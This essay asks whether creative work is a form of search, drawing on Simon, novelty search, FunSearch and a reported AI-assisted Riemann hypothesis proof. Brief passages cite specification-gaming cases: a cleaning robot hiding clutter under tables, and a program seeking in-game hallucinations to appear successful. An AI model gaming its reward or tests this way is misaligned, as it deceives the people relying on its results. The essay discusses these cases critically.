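Csikszentmihalyi also pointed out that graduate students arrive with seventeen years of practice at solving problems, yet few can find an important one for a thesis. He took this as a sign that finding and solving problems may require different, even opposite, ways of thinking, though he admitted that there was little hard evidence. Simon could argue instead that the students have practised searching in spaces their teachers set up, and may lack the knowledge to search for a problem.

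A year before the exchange, Simon had described how people might search for problems. Someone picking wildflowers on a mountain may notice a vein of gold without looking for it. He suggested that people find new problems in the same way, when something surprises them while they are trying to solve old ones.

Simon's own example came from 1935, when he was a student in Chicago writing a paper on how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. One part of the organisation looked after the grounds, another employed the people who led activities, and the two often disagreed about how to divide the money. Simon had studied economics, so he expected officials to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, and to move money to the better use until an extra dollar achieved as much in either.

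He saw no sign that anyone thought this way, and on reflection he couldn't see how they could, because nobody knew how to weigh better-led games against more attractive grounds. This gave him a new problem, which was how people make decisions when they can't do the calculation that economic theory requires. The first part of his answer was that people adopt the goals of their own unit, so the maintenance staff wanted more maintenance. Later he developed the idea of bounded rationality, that people reason with limited knowledge and computing power, and often settle for a solution that is good enough. Heuristic search is one way to find such a solution. In 1987 he wrote that the problem had lasted him fifty-two years and that he had never needed another.

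The story makes problem finding less mysterious. Simon's training gave him an expectation, his observations contradicted it, and he asked why. KEKADA, the program that he and Kulkarni based on Krebs's notebooks, follows up surprises in much the same way, so the idea is specific enough to test. But Simon and Kulkarni hadn't worked out what they would need to add for KEKADA to discover bounded rationality. Simon was also recalling an event from half a century earlier, and he first wrote that he was "perhaps, initially" surprised, then treated surprise as a key element in the discovery.

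Surprise also can't fully explain why Simon pursued this problem. Officials often fail to follow textbooks, and another student might have concluded that Milwaukee needed better accountants. Simon saw the officials' behaviour as a clue to how everyone reasons. To explain that choice as search, we would need to know how he judged which surprises were worth pursuing. He also didn't find the first problem by himself. The playgrounds were relevant to his professor's study of relations between school boards and city governments.

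### Houses, fugues and battleships

Even if surprise can supply a question, the question may be as ill-defined as "design a house", which gives a solver nothing definite to search. Simon (1973) argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that solving such problems requires no new kind of mental process, because there is no real boundary between them and well-structured ones.

In Simon's view, choosing a single chess move may be a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is not. Chess seems well structured because its rules are exact and in principle every position has a best move. But in most positions no player can calculate far enough to find that move, so players rely on rough estimates. An opponent's unexpected reply then forces a player to rethink the position.

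Simon thought an architect works in much the same way. The client provides a few requirements, such as the number of rooms and a budget. The task then brings other requirements to mind. Thinking about a house leads the architect to a floor plan and a structure, then from the structure to supports, a roof and utilities, and from utilities to heating. To plan the heating, the architect recalls or looks up the indoor temperature to maintain, the coldest weather to expect and the heat that the walls will lose. With these figures, the architect has a definite problem and a way to test a solution.

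Simon's system has two parts that take turns. One searches within the current problem space. The other detects features of the work so far and retrieves related knowledge from memory, such as new goals, constraints or options. This knowledge changes the problem space for the next round of search. Composing a fugue could work this way. Simon cited a study by Walter Reitman in which a composer began with almost no constraint except that the piece should be a fugue, and generated the others along the way.

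The order of the steps can affect the result. An architect who designs the front of a house before the floor plan will probably produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Simon suggested that differences in style can arise this way without anyone choosing a style. This is one of the more persuasive parts of his paper, because it shows how a search can produce what looks like a personal vision just from a habit of working.

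Simon argued that the process he described would be enough for design work, but he didn't test his account on architects. It explains well how someone with experience turns a vague request into a precise one, but it is weaker where the requirements conflict. Simon quoted a description of how the British navy designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments each adding requirements for guns, engines, boats and so on. Late in the process they found that they couldn't satisfy everyone, and met to agree on the compromises that would do least harm to the ship's value. Someone had to judge how much armour to give up for speed, the same difficulty that Simon had noticed in Milwaukee.

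Architects make such judgements too. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and Simon remarked that this didn't greatly disturb Wright. An architect can remember that a roof should keep out the rain, but not how much a dry floor matters compared with the shape of the roof, unless the architect has already learned or decided that. So Simon's argument explains much of how people structure a problem, but it takes for granted most of the values that guide them.

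### Searching without a target

A search might need less guidance from values than this suggests. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley devised novelty search, a method that ignores the goal and looks only for behaviour different from what it has already found.

Lehman and Stanley designed novelty search for evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, make changed copies of the best ones and repeat the process. "Best" usually means closest to the goal, which can be misleading. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers further in. People working on the nine-dot problem make a similar mistake when they try to cross out as many dots as possible with each line.

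In one experiment, the algorithm had to evolve a small neural network that could steer a simulated robot through a maze in a limited time. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that showed the direction of the exit. A goal-driven version of the algorithm favoured robots that finished close to the exit. But the mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot that finished in a dead end could score well even though it would have had to go back a long way to get out.

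Novelty search favoured robots that finished far from where other robots had finished. A robot's novelty is the average distance from its final position *x* to the *k* nearest final positions of others:

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μₖ*)]

Here *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are those nearest positions, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they first appeared. An invented example with *k* = 3 shows how the two methods differ.

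| Where the robot stops | Distance to exit | Distances to the three nearest positions | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a dead end by the exit | 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| In a little-visited corridor | 80 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |

The goal-driven algorithm makes more copies of the first robot because that robot is closer to the exit. Novelty search makes more copies of the second, and some of those may go further along the corridor and eventually reach the exit.

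Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search produced a successful robot after testing significantly fewer candidates than goal-driven search. In the harder of their two mazes, it also succeeded significantly more often, while goal-driven search tended to get stuck in the dead end just below the exit. When they evolved two-legged robots, those from novelty search walked significantly further.

Novelty search is more selective than trying everything. Many different networks can steer a robot to the same spot, and the method treats them as one behaviour, so it has far fewer behaviours to explore than networks. It also keeps an archive of past behaviours, which makes it less likely to return to them. The networks start small and grow, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

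These results help defend the search account in one respect. Someone can reach a valuable result without aiming at it, and consistently preferring the unfamiliar may guide them better than a sense of progress. A scientist who follows up whatever looks odd could be searching this way, as could an art student who keeps turning objects over.

But novelty search still relies on people to decide what matters. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they stopped, and they acknowledge that the measure has to suit the task. If they had compared robots by how often they turned, a robot could have earned a high score by spinning on the spot. Their program also checked whether each robot had reached the exit, to determine when to end the search. Without that check, the search would have continued to produce robots without counting any of them as a success. A creative product has to be valuable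 as well as new, and novelty search selects only for newness.

Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures, shows the same division of labour. The pictures that led to the skull didn't look like skulls, and visitors had kept them because they found them interesting for other reasons. A program that tried to breed towards a finished picture did badly even after 30,000 generations. Since a search can work without a fixed target, the fact that creators often don't know where they are going doesn't rule out search. The other half of the objection still holds, because someone has to recognise what is worth keeping.

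### When the standard itself changes

That recognition is hardest to explain when a creator changes people's idea of what is good. On 31 March 1913, a concert Arnold Schoenberg was conducting in Vienna ended in a riot during a song by Alban Berg. Many listeners hated this kind of music, but composers later used Schoenberg's techniques in film scores, musicals and jazz. In *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Sean Dorrance Kelly uses Schoenberg to argue that the most fundamental kind of creativity changes "what we count as good".

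Kelly contrasts this with Go, where a strategy is good "if and only if it wins". Players learned from AlphaGo that some moves they had dismissed were good, but they still judged moves by whether they helped to win. Kelly accepts that a program could easily change its own rules of composition and produce music as unfamiliar as Schoenberg's was. He thinks that wouldn't be enough, because Schoenberg's listeners accepted his music as good because they came to hear in it a vision of modern life. Kelly also denies that we could properly hear such a vision in a machine's music. Whether he is right depends on whether creativity requires an agent.

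This argument goes further than the earlier one about changing the rules. Kekulé's ring changed which ideas chemists could accept, but not how they evaluated them. If Schoenberg also changed how people evaluated music, any search that used the standards of 1900, however long, would have rejected his work.

A defender can reply that a program can learn standards, as language models did when they were trained on admired authors' works and produced writing that expert judges liked. This answers the objection that a search needs an explicit rule for quality, but not Kelly's objection. A program that had learned its standards from Viennese audiences before 1913 would probably have rated Schoenberg's music as poorly as they did.

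Another reply is that people can also search for standards. A change of standard must count as an improvement by some criterion, or any change would be as good as any other. Schoenberg may have judged his new way of composing by broader aims he already had, such as making coherent and expressive music. If so, he changed a local standard by applying a more general one. Holyoak may have done something similar on a small scale when he kept the unplanned ending of "The Sifter". The reply is plausible, but "coherent and expressive" is so vague that almost any piece could qualify, and Kelly could say that Schoenberg changed what those words meant in music.

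The search might also take place across a whole society. Csikszentmihalyi describes creativity as a cycle in which individuals produce variations, a field selects some of them and the culture passes those on. In art, the field is made up of critics, dealers, curators, teachers and other artists, who judge what survives. This resembles Campbell's blind variation and selective retention, except that one person produces a variation and others decide whether to keep it. The cycle may also explain how standards change without anyone planning it. Csikszentmihalyi and a co-author suggest that the art world's constant need for novelty wears out each style in turn, and that Pop Art succeeded partly because interest in Abstract Expressionism was fading.

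The problem-solving account was meant to explain what happens in a creator's mind, and moving the search into society leaves some of that unexplained. Gregor Mendel did his experiments on heredity about forty years before other scientists recognised their importance. Csikszentmihalyi concludes that Mendel's creativity lay partly in how later biologists used his results. A psychologist who wants to know how Mendel thought needs a further explanation. And if the only test of success is what people eventually admire, nobody can apply it during the work, so it can't have guided anyone's search.

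Kelly's argument is therefore a serious problem for the reduction claim, at least until someone can say how a creator judges a new standard before others accept it. It has less force against the process claim, that people in fact create by searching, because most creative people don't change standards much. Kelly himself says that only creativity that defies tradition needs this sensitivity to society. His example of an average composer is Oscar Straus, who wrote operettas, a form that audiences already knew how to judge. Nothing in Kelly's argument rules out that Straus found his tunes by searching for them.

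## What do proofs found by AI add?

Mathematics lets us test the search account outside games. A mathematician has no short list of legal moves to choose from, and a proof may need concepts that nobody has defined yet. But once someone has written out every step of a proof, a computer can check it. In 2026 AI systems solved many famous open problems, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Experts value that proof far more than Move 37, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from search.

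### Finding a solution and checking one

Suppose we want to colour a map of 50 countries, each in one piece, with three colours so that no neighbours match. Checking a finished colouring is easy, because 50 countries have at most 144 pairs of neighbours. Finding one that works can be much harder. There are 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, ways to colour the map, and a computer trying a billion a second could need more than 20 million years. Each extra country triples the number of colourings but adds only a few pairs to check.

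Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a fast method can check. P versus NP asks whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked fast can also be solved fast. Most experts think the classes are different, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported two proofs of a related conjecture, VP versus VNP.

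The P versus NP question applies to mathematics because a computer can quickly check a fully written-out proof. If P equalled NP and a method for solving such problems were fast in practice, a computer could find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. Kurt Gödel raised essentially this possibility in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in his 2006 blog post *Reasons to believe* that creative leaps would have no special value if P equalled NP, because solving a problem would then be fundamentally no harder than recognising the solution. Anyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart, and anyone who could follow a proof would be Gauss. He offered this as one reason to believe that P and NP differ.

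Knowing whether P equals NP would tell us less about human creativity than this suggests, because the question concerns worst cases. If P and NP differ, no fast method can colour every map that has a solution, but one might still colour nearly every map that anyone draws. Creative work doesn't require solving every case either, since a composer needs only one good symphony and a mathematician who can't prove one conjecture can try another. If P equals NP, the method might still be too slow to use, because it might take *n*^100 steps for a map of *n* countries, which is about 10^170 steps for 50 countries.

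Aaronson's comparison with Mozart also needs a test for good music that a computer can run. A listener's brain arguably performs some computation, so a program could imitate the listener and search for the music that the imitation rates most highly. But a powerful search would also find music that the imitation wrongly rates highly. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter might hide things under tables.

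The search account is consistent with finding a solution being harder than checking one. Newell and Simon thought people needed heuristics because they could not examine every possibility. If P and NP differ, no fast method will remove the need for heuristics in every case, and a person who can guess where to look will keep an advantage over one who can't.

### A search for programs

Some AI mathematics is plainly search. FunSearch, a system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2023, looked for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. Each point has *n* coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be.

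With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points and about 10^1975 possible sets of them, so nobody can try them all. Checking one set is easy because any two points determine the third on their line. For a set of 512 points, a program goes through 130,816 pairs and checks whether the third point is also in the set.

One way to build a cap set is to rank all the points, then go down the ranking and add each point unless it completes a line. The size of the set depends on the ranking. Suppose we put the points without any 2s first. There are 256 of them, and no three form a line, because every line has a coordinate where its three points have the values 0, 1 and 2. But every remaining point completes a line with two points already in the set, which we can find by changing all its 2s to 0s or all its 2s to 1s. This ranking therefore produces a set of 256 points, while the largest cap set known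 before FunSearch had 496.

Duede explains in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* how FunSearch looks for better rankings. The researchers write a program with one function missing, the one that scores each point. A language model trained on computer code writes that function. The system runs the program, checks that the result is a cap set, and stores the program with the size of the set as its score. For the next round, it shows the model several high-scoring programs from different groups in its database and prompts it to write an improved version. After about a million rounds, FunSearch had found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points.

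The states in this search are scoring functions, the moves are the model's rewrites, and the test is the size of the cap set. The language model acts as the heuristic because it generates plausible programs, whereas random changes would mostly produce nonsense. FunSearch is also a working example of Ventura and Brown's advice to search for short programs that produce good works. Its result supports the sufficiency claim, since experts valued the problem and none of them knew the answer.

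Duede thinks the approach was probably creative too, but not mathematically creative. A solution can be correct without the approach being creative. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A computer that adds the numbers one by one gets the same answer without using this pattern. Duede defines disciplinary creativity as the creative use of a discipline's own expertise on a problem its experts value.

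A computer can extend this kind of creativity. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a finite list, then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists. The mathematicians had the idea that reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list, and the computer carried out checks that people could in principle do by hand.

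In Duede's view, FunSearch displaces disciplinary creativity. Nobody had trained its language model specifically for mathematics, only the evaluator contained anything about cap sets, and the same framework works on unrelated problems. This view understates the mathematicians' contribution. Building a cap set by ranking points was a mathematical decision, and Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, had earlier helped prove a well-known upper limit on the size of cap sets. Still, the hard part was finding a good ranking, and the mathematicians did not need to know what one would look like.

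### Who found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628, which is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

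Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November 2026. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had Claude work on combining two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy setting". He says he guided Claude to the right comparable situation for the real problem, and from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

One of the ideas developed from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To limit how many points a curve can have, Stepanov built a function that has a repeated zero at each point. A function of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if the zero at each point repeats ten times, there can be at most 100 points. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and mathematicians detect it by taking derivatives. Whole numbers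 have no obvious derivative, so the method doesn't carry over to them directly.

Alpöge says the ideas from the toy setting led them to look at chains of theta lifts, an existing tool of number theory, in which each link imitates some multiplicity. For a sum over primes and their powers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* links, which means 1,000 links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge said this suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Using a known tool in such an unexpected way is close to what Boden calls combinational creativity.

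Alpöge therefore chose the problem and the general approach, and Claude supplied at least one central idea and most of the technical work at the end. The psychologist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have done it alone, because a brilliant mathematician guided the whole process. The accounts support his description of how the proof was found, but they can't show that the guidance was necessary, since we don't know what Claude would have done without Alpöge. Alpöge also had help from a different AI system. His timeline begins on 6 October with an argument that OpenAI had released, which he recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

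Almost all of this relies on the account of one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He wrote it within days of the events, which makes him a better witness than Simon was to his own discoveries. But he says that he has little mastery of the area the later steps belong to, and that he was roughly paraphrasing Claude's summary of them.

### How much of it was search?

AlphaGo's design is published, so we can work out how a search could have reached Move 37. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) says that the Riemann proof came from patient prompting of an unreleased model. Anthropic hasn't explained how that model works in comparable detail, so we can only ask where search might have been involved.

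Training is one possibility. Dharna and colleagues explain that developers first train such models on huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards, to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. This trial and error is a search through ways of solving problems, and it could have given Claude good mathematical heuristics before Alpöge asked it anything.

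Claude may also have searched while working on the proof. A language model can write down an approach and switch to another when the first fails. Alpöge describes a period of great confusion, and on 20 October the pair settled on a different function to sum, so they abandoned at least one formulation. But his timeline lists the important advances and doesn't count the failures between them, so we can't tell whether Claude proposed √*X* after rejecting twenty other lengths or wrote it down at once, as KataGo's network proposes Move 37 before any search.

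The case for search is strongest for the final write-up. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If a step fails, the writer can revise it and try again, and a program can run the check as many times as needed. This would explain how Claude could produce 17 million lines without a person reading them, but it explains much less about where the idea of a long chain came from.

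The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that a machine can contribute something new, surprising and valuable to mathematics. It is only indirect evidence for the sufficiency claim, that search can do so. FunSearch made a much smaller discovery, but it is better evidence about search because we know its states, moves and test.

### A proof that nobody understands yet

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the proof had passed every check by 21 November, including one by a second, independently written program. The checks show that the steps follow logically, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the files is the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein shows exactly how the files state it and explains why the wording is right.

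Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein had several AI models help write a 265-page guide for human readers. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, but it doesn't fully prove any of them. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

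Whether the proof contains important new ideas is also uncertain. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that people prized such problems partly because a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Williams (2026) quotes him in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, but says the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it offers ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

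There are early signs that it might. McBurnett reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, made the proof about 58 times shorter. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis, assuming three published theorems hold. A method's success on another problem is better evidence of a useful idea than the original proof is, but the broader hypothesis is closely related to the original, and Alpöge had expected the method to work on it.

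Some philosophers and mathematicians think a proof has to do more than pass a check. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true, so proofs came with understanding.

Tao had made a related argument that summer in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. According to McBurnett, he said mathematicians should care less about being the first to solve a problem and more about digesting proofs, which includes explaining and refereeing them. For Tao, the most valuable step comes when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

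This matters for the search account because a search succeeds when its result passes a test. Lean tests whether a proof is correct, so a search that relies on Lean can reach a correct proof without producing any insight. Toivanen and colleagues' poetry solver had a similar weakness, but correctness is worth much more in mathematics than suitable words are in a poem. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks the proof may be mathematics' Move 37 moment and notes that hundreds of results begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results are now proven, so calling the proof an "empty triumph" is too harsh.

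A readable argument can still be wrong. Alessandro Masullo had written a rival 940-page manuscript without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI programs translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

Both sides of Duede's distinction apply to the Riemann proof. Alpöge used number theory to choose the approach, so in that part the computer extended a mathematician's creativity. He couldn't fully follow some later parts, so there the computer displaced his expertise. But number theory remained central to Claude's argument even in those parts, whereas FunSearch relied on general-purpose programming.

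### Must AI also ask the question?

Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) complains that critics are raising their standard for creativity. He adds that AI currently can't meet the new standard, almost by definition, because mathematicians take years to decide that a question is important, and the best models have been able to do independent research for less than a year.

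He is right about the standard. Even Riemann's question took time to become famous. David Hilbert put it on his list of leading problems in 1900, 41 years after Riemann proposed it. But the demand that machines find problems is older than their recent successes. Csikszentmihalyi made it of BACON in 1988. A fairer test would be whether mathematicians choose to work on a question without knowing where it came from. A model could pass that test within months, and its question wouldn't need to be as good as Riemann's.

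### When testing an idea is slow

Proofs are unusually easy to check, so success in mathematics may be weak evidence about other creative work. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

Some ideas outside mathematics also have a clear test, but running it takes much longer than checking a proof in Lean. Dharna and colleagues mention discovery programs that proposed scientific experiments which people at first dismissed as impossible and later validated. So a program can produce valuable ideas even in a field where testing them is slow.

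Suppose we asked a model to invent a better way of training AI systems. It could test an idea by training a system and measuring the result. But each experiment would take time and money, so the model could not try a million ideas as FunSearch did. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. It gives the chance of finding at least one good idea, assuming that each attempt is independent and the test is always right.

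| Chance that one idea is good | 20 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | More than 99.9% |

A source of ideas that looks hopeless with 20 tests can look very good with 10,000. The difference between the rows hardly matters when a system has plenty of tests, but with only 20, better ideas raise the chance of success ninefold. So if a model succeeds more often in mathematics than in slower kinds of research, that doesn't have to mean it is creative only in mathematics.

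The tests also differ in reliability. Lean would reject a false step in a proof, but a trained system may score well on a performance test through a trick rather than a real improvement. In one case collected by Dharna and colleagues, a program sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to appear successful. A model relying on such a test could use its few experiments on ideas that only look good.

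If a model failed at such a task, we could let it try again with many more experiments to see whether it had lacked ideas or only experiments. If it then succeeded, having too few experiments would explain most of the failure. Human results would need a similar check. A successful human method may be the one that worked out of many attempts, so we would have to know how many researchers with the same limit on experiments found nothing as good.

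## Does creativity need an agent who means it?

The proof checker Lean accepts a correct proof whoever or whatever wrote it, but most philosophers of creativity think a new and valuable thing is creative only if it came about in the right way. They disagree about which way is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal with the most explicit support is that the thing must be brought about by an agent, meaning someone or something that acts with aims, understanding or intentions. If this agency condition is right, a search can produce something that looks creative without anyone having been creative.

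### Dunes, paint and rubber

Wind can blow desert sand into a beautiful pattern that has never existed before, but few people would call the wind creative. Similarly, someone may call an arrangement of stones on a beach creative, then learn that the waves put them there. The stones are still interesting to look at, but "creative" no longer seems like the right word.

An agent's involvement isn't enough either. A snowboarder may leave tracks that form a pleasing pattern when seen from high above. The snowboarder is acting deliberately, but doesn't intend to make a pattern.

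Gaut (2003), in *Creativity and imagination*, imagines that someone covers him in paint and locks him in a dark room with a blank canvas. He thrashes about for hours trying to escape and unknowingly covers the canvas with a stunningly good abstract painting. The painting is original and valuable, but he made it purely by chance, so he wasn't being creative. Creative work can still involve luck if the person makes use of it, for example by realising that an overheard remark solves a problem.

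In Gaut's next example, which is directed at search, someone works systematically through all the relevant possibilities and comes across an original and valuable result. Gaut denies that this is creative, because the procedure is mechanical. A real case he gives is Charles Goodyear, who dropped all sorts of substances into liquid rubber, including cream cheese, before he found that sulphur would vulcanise it. Gaut uses the word "flair" for what a maker must contribute to rule out chance and mechanical procedure.

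### Does the objection apply to guided search?

Goodyear is an awkward example because he knew what he was looking for and could recognise it when he found it. Helliwell argues in *Can AI create with flair?* that a mechanical search needs some understanding to get results, either of the options and the reasons for testing them or of what would count as success. If flair is a matter of understanding, it may not exclude mechanical search.

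Gaut rejects the idea that creative people are those who can survey the most possibilities. The chess computer Deep Blue examined vastly more positions than Garry Kasparov could, yet Gaut considers it the epitome of an uncreative way to play. He thinks this method would be uncreative even if the player were conscious. His example is Shallow Pink, an invented conscious person who plays by exactly the same method and can imagine moves, but still plays mechanically. Kasparov considers relatively few moves, but they tend to be strong and surprising, and Gaut thinks much of Kasparov's creativity lies in selecting them.

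Newell and Simon could accept nearly all of this, because heuristics pick out the few moves worth considering. Gaut's argument therefore counts only against exhaustive search, though it also gives some reason to doubt the reduction claim. Gaut traces Kasparov's choices to his experience, knowledge of chess history, technique and talent. Such knowledge can guide a search, but it is not itself a search. A defender of the reduction claim would have to add, as Campbell did, that people first gained this knowledge by searching.

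Gaut also doubts that anyone could generate good metaphors mechanically. Chess has exact rules and a clear test of success, but no set of rules specifies what counts as a metaphor. We can't identify metaphors by their obvious falsity, because many obvious falsehoods aren't metaphors, and the metaphor "no man is an island" is literally true. This is a good argument against listing all metaphors and checking each one, but it has less force against a program that learns from examples. GPT-5's poem for Holyoak compared mistakes to ashes. The comparison may be bland, but the model didn't need a definition of figurative language to write it.

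### What an agent has to contribute

Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, describe two versions of the agency condition and don't choose between them. In the simpler version, a thing is creative only if it is the non-accidental result of someone's intentional action, which can be mental. The fuller version comes from Gaut and requires the maker to show flair. Gaut later explained that flair involves acting with a purpose, understanding the field, judging when its rules apply, and evaluating the work along the way, knowing when to continue, change direction or stop.

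Neither version requires the maker to foresee the result. Gaut thinks nobody can act creatively by following an exact plan that fixes both the outcome and the steps towards it, so the intention has to leave something open. Holyoak, for example, intended to write a poem about memory, but he didn't intend to write about a snowflake until he found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary.

Some ideas come when people aren't doing anything deliberate. Bertrand Russell reported that while writing *Principia Mathematica* he often went to bed unable to solve a problem and woke up knowing the answer. Gaut calls this passive creativity. Russell meets the agency condition only if the work he did before going to sleep counts. But a condition that loose might also cover a programmer who builds a search, goes home and finds a solution on the screen the next morning.

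The philosopher Matthew Kieran argues that a person can show minimal creativity by making valuable new things for any reason, but that what he calls exemplary creativity requires valuing creativity for its own sake. He cites psychological research on rewards, including an experiment in which children made less creative drawings when the experimenters offered them a prize.

Gaut replies that rewards sometimes help. In one study, psychology students thought of more creative titles for short stories when offered money. The inventor Paul MacCready said he took up human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay his debts. Gaut also contrasts creativity with generosity. We conclude that a gift to charity wasn't generous if the giver only wanted to look good, but if someone paints a wonderful picture only to become famous, we may admire them less without denying that they were creative.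 This seems right, so lacking the right motive can't show that a person or a program isn't creative at all.

Paul and Stokes also argue that "creative" is a term of praise, and that praise is appropriate only for someone responsible for what they did. The table compares these requirements with guided search.

| Requirement | A poet searching for a line | A program searching for a line |
|---|---|---|
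| Purpose | Wants to write a poem | Has a goal, but people usually set it |
| Understanding | Knows what the words mean and why a line fails | Has relevant skills, but critics doubt that it understands |
| Judgement and evaluation | Rejects weak lines and decides when to stop | Can test lines, if it has a good test |
| Valuing creativity for itself (exemplary creativity only) | May or may not | Little reason to think so |
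| Responsibility | Can take credit or blame | The credit may belong to its makers |

A poet can search and still meet every requirement for creativity. The disagreement is about programs, and much of it concerns understanding. Helliwell argues that AI can have flair if we accept skill in place of understanding. That would make it much easier for programs to qualify, but it gives up part of what Gaut wanted flair to include. A player can be highly skilled at finding good moves but unable to tell when a change in the rules would make them bad.

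### Why think that agency is essential?

Paul and Stokes offer three arguments, and say that none is conclusive by itself. They begin with how we defend our judgements. If Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* creative and Phil asks why, she will probably talk about how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, what he wanted to express, and how he departed from cubism and surrealism. They conclude that even when we call a finished object creative, we are implicitly judging how someone made it.

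They then consider sentences that sound like nonsense, such as "That sunset is creative" and "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it". They think these sentences show how we use the word "creative", but don't draw a strong conclusion from them about the nature of creativity.

Finally, Paul and Stokes imagine a world where people produce art, tools and solutions by instinct, as easily as we breathe. Nobody there intends to make these things, and they think such a world would contain no creativity.

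The Pollock example is persuasive that process matters to creativity, but less persuasive that agency does. A machine could also drip paint in an unusual way, and only some of Maggie's reasons depend on what Pollock intended. Some philosophers would reject even the claim about process. Monroe Beardsley thought a work's creativity lies in how its audience experiences it, not in how the artist produced it.

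It's also hard to say whether the people who create by instinct are creative. If they can deal with a problem that none of them has ever met, their instincts are far more flexible than breathing, and we might well call them creative. If they can only repeat a fixed set of responses, they seem uncreative for a different reason, which is that they can't produce anything new.

### The employee who doesn't know Spanish

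In *What is Creativity?*, Hertzmann raises a related objection to creative machines. He asks us to imagine an employee who knows no Spanish but has to write a Spanish poem. The employee follows exact rules, which may be very complicated and involve rolling dice, and produces a poem that readers find original and wonderful. Hertzmann expects most people to agree that the employee isn't creative. Computers also follow their instructions exactly, so he concludes that they aren't creative either. He notes that this is a variant of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

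Hertzmann is right about the employee. But the rules must contain a great deal of information about Spanish and poetry. If a poet wrote them, the poet may deserve the credit. If training produced them, nobody chose them one by one. In that case, the employee corresponds to the computer's processor, which carries out each step, and the possible creator is the whole system.

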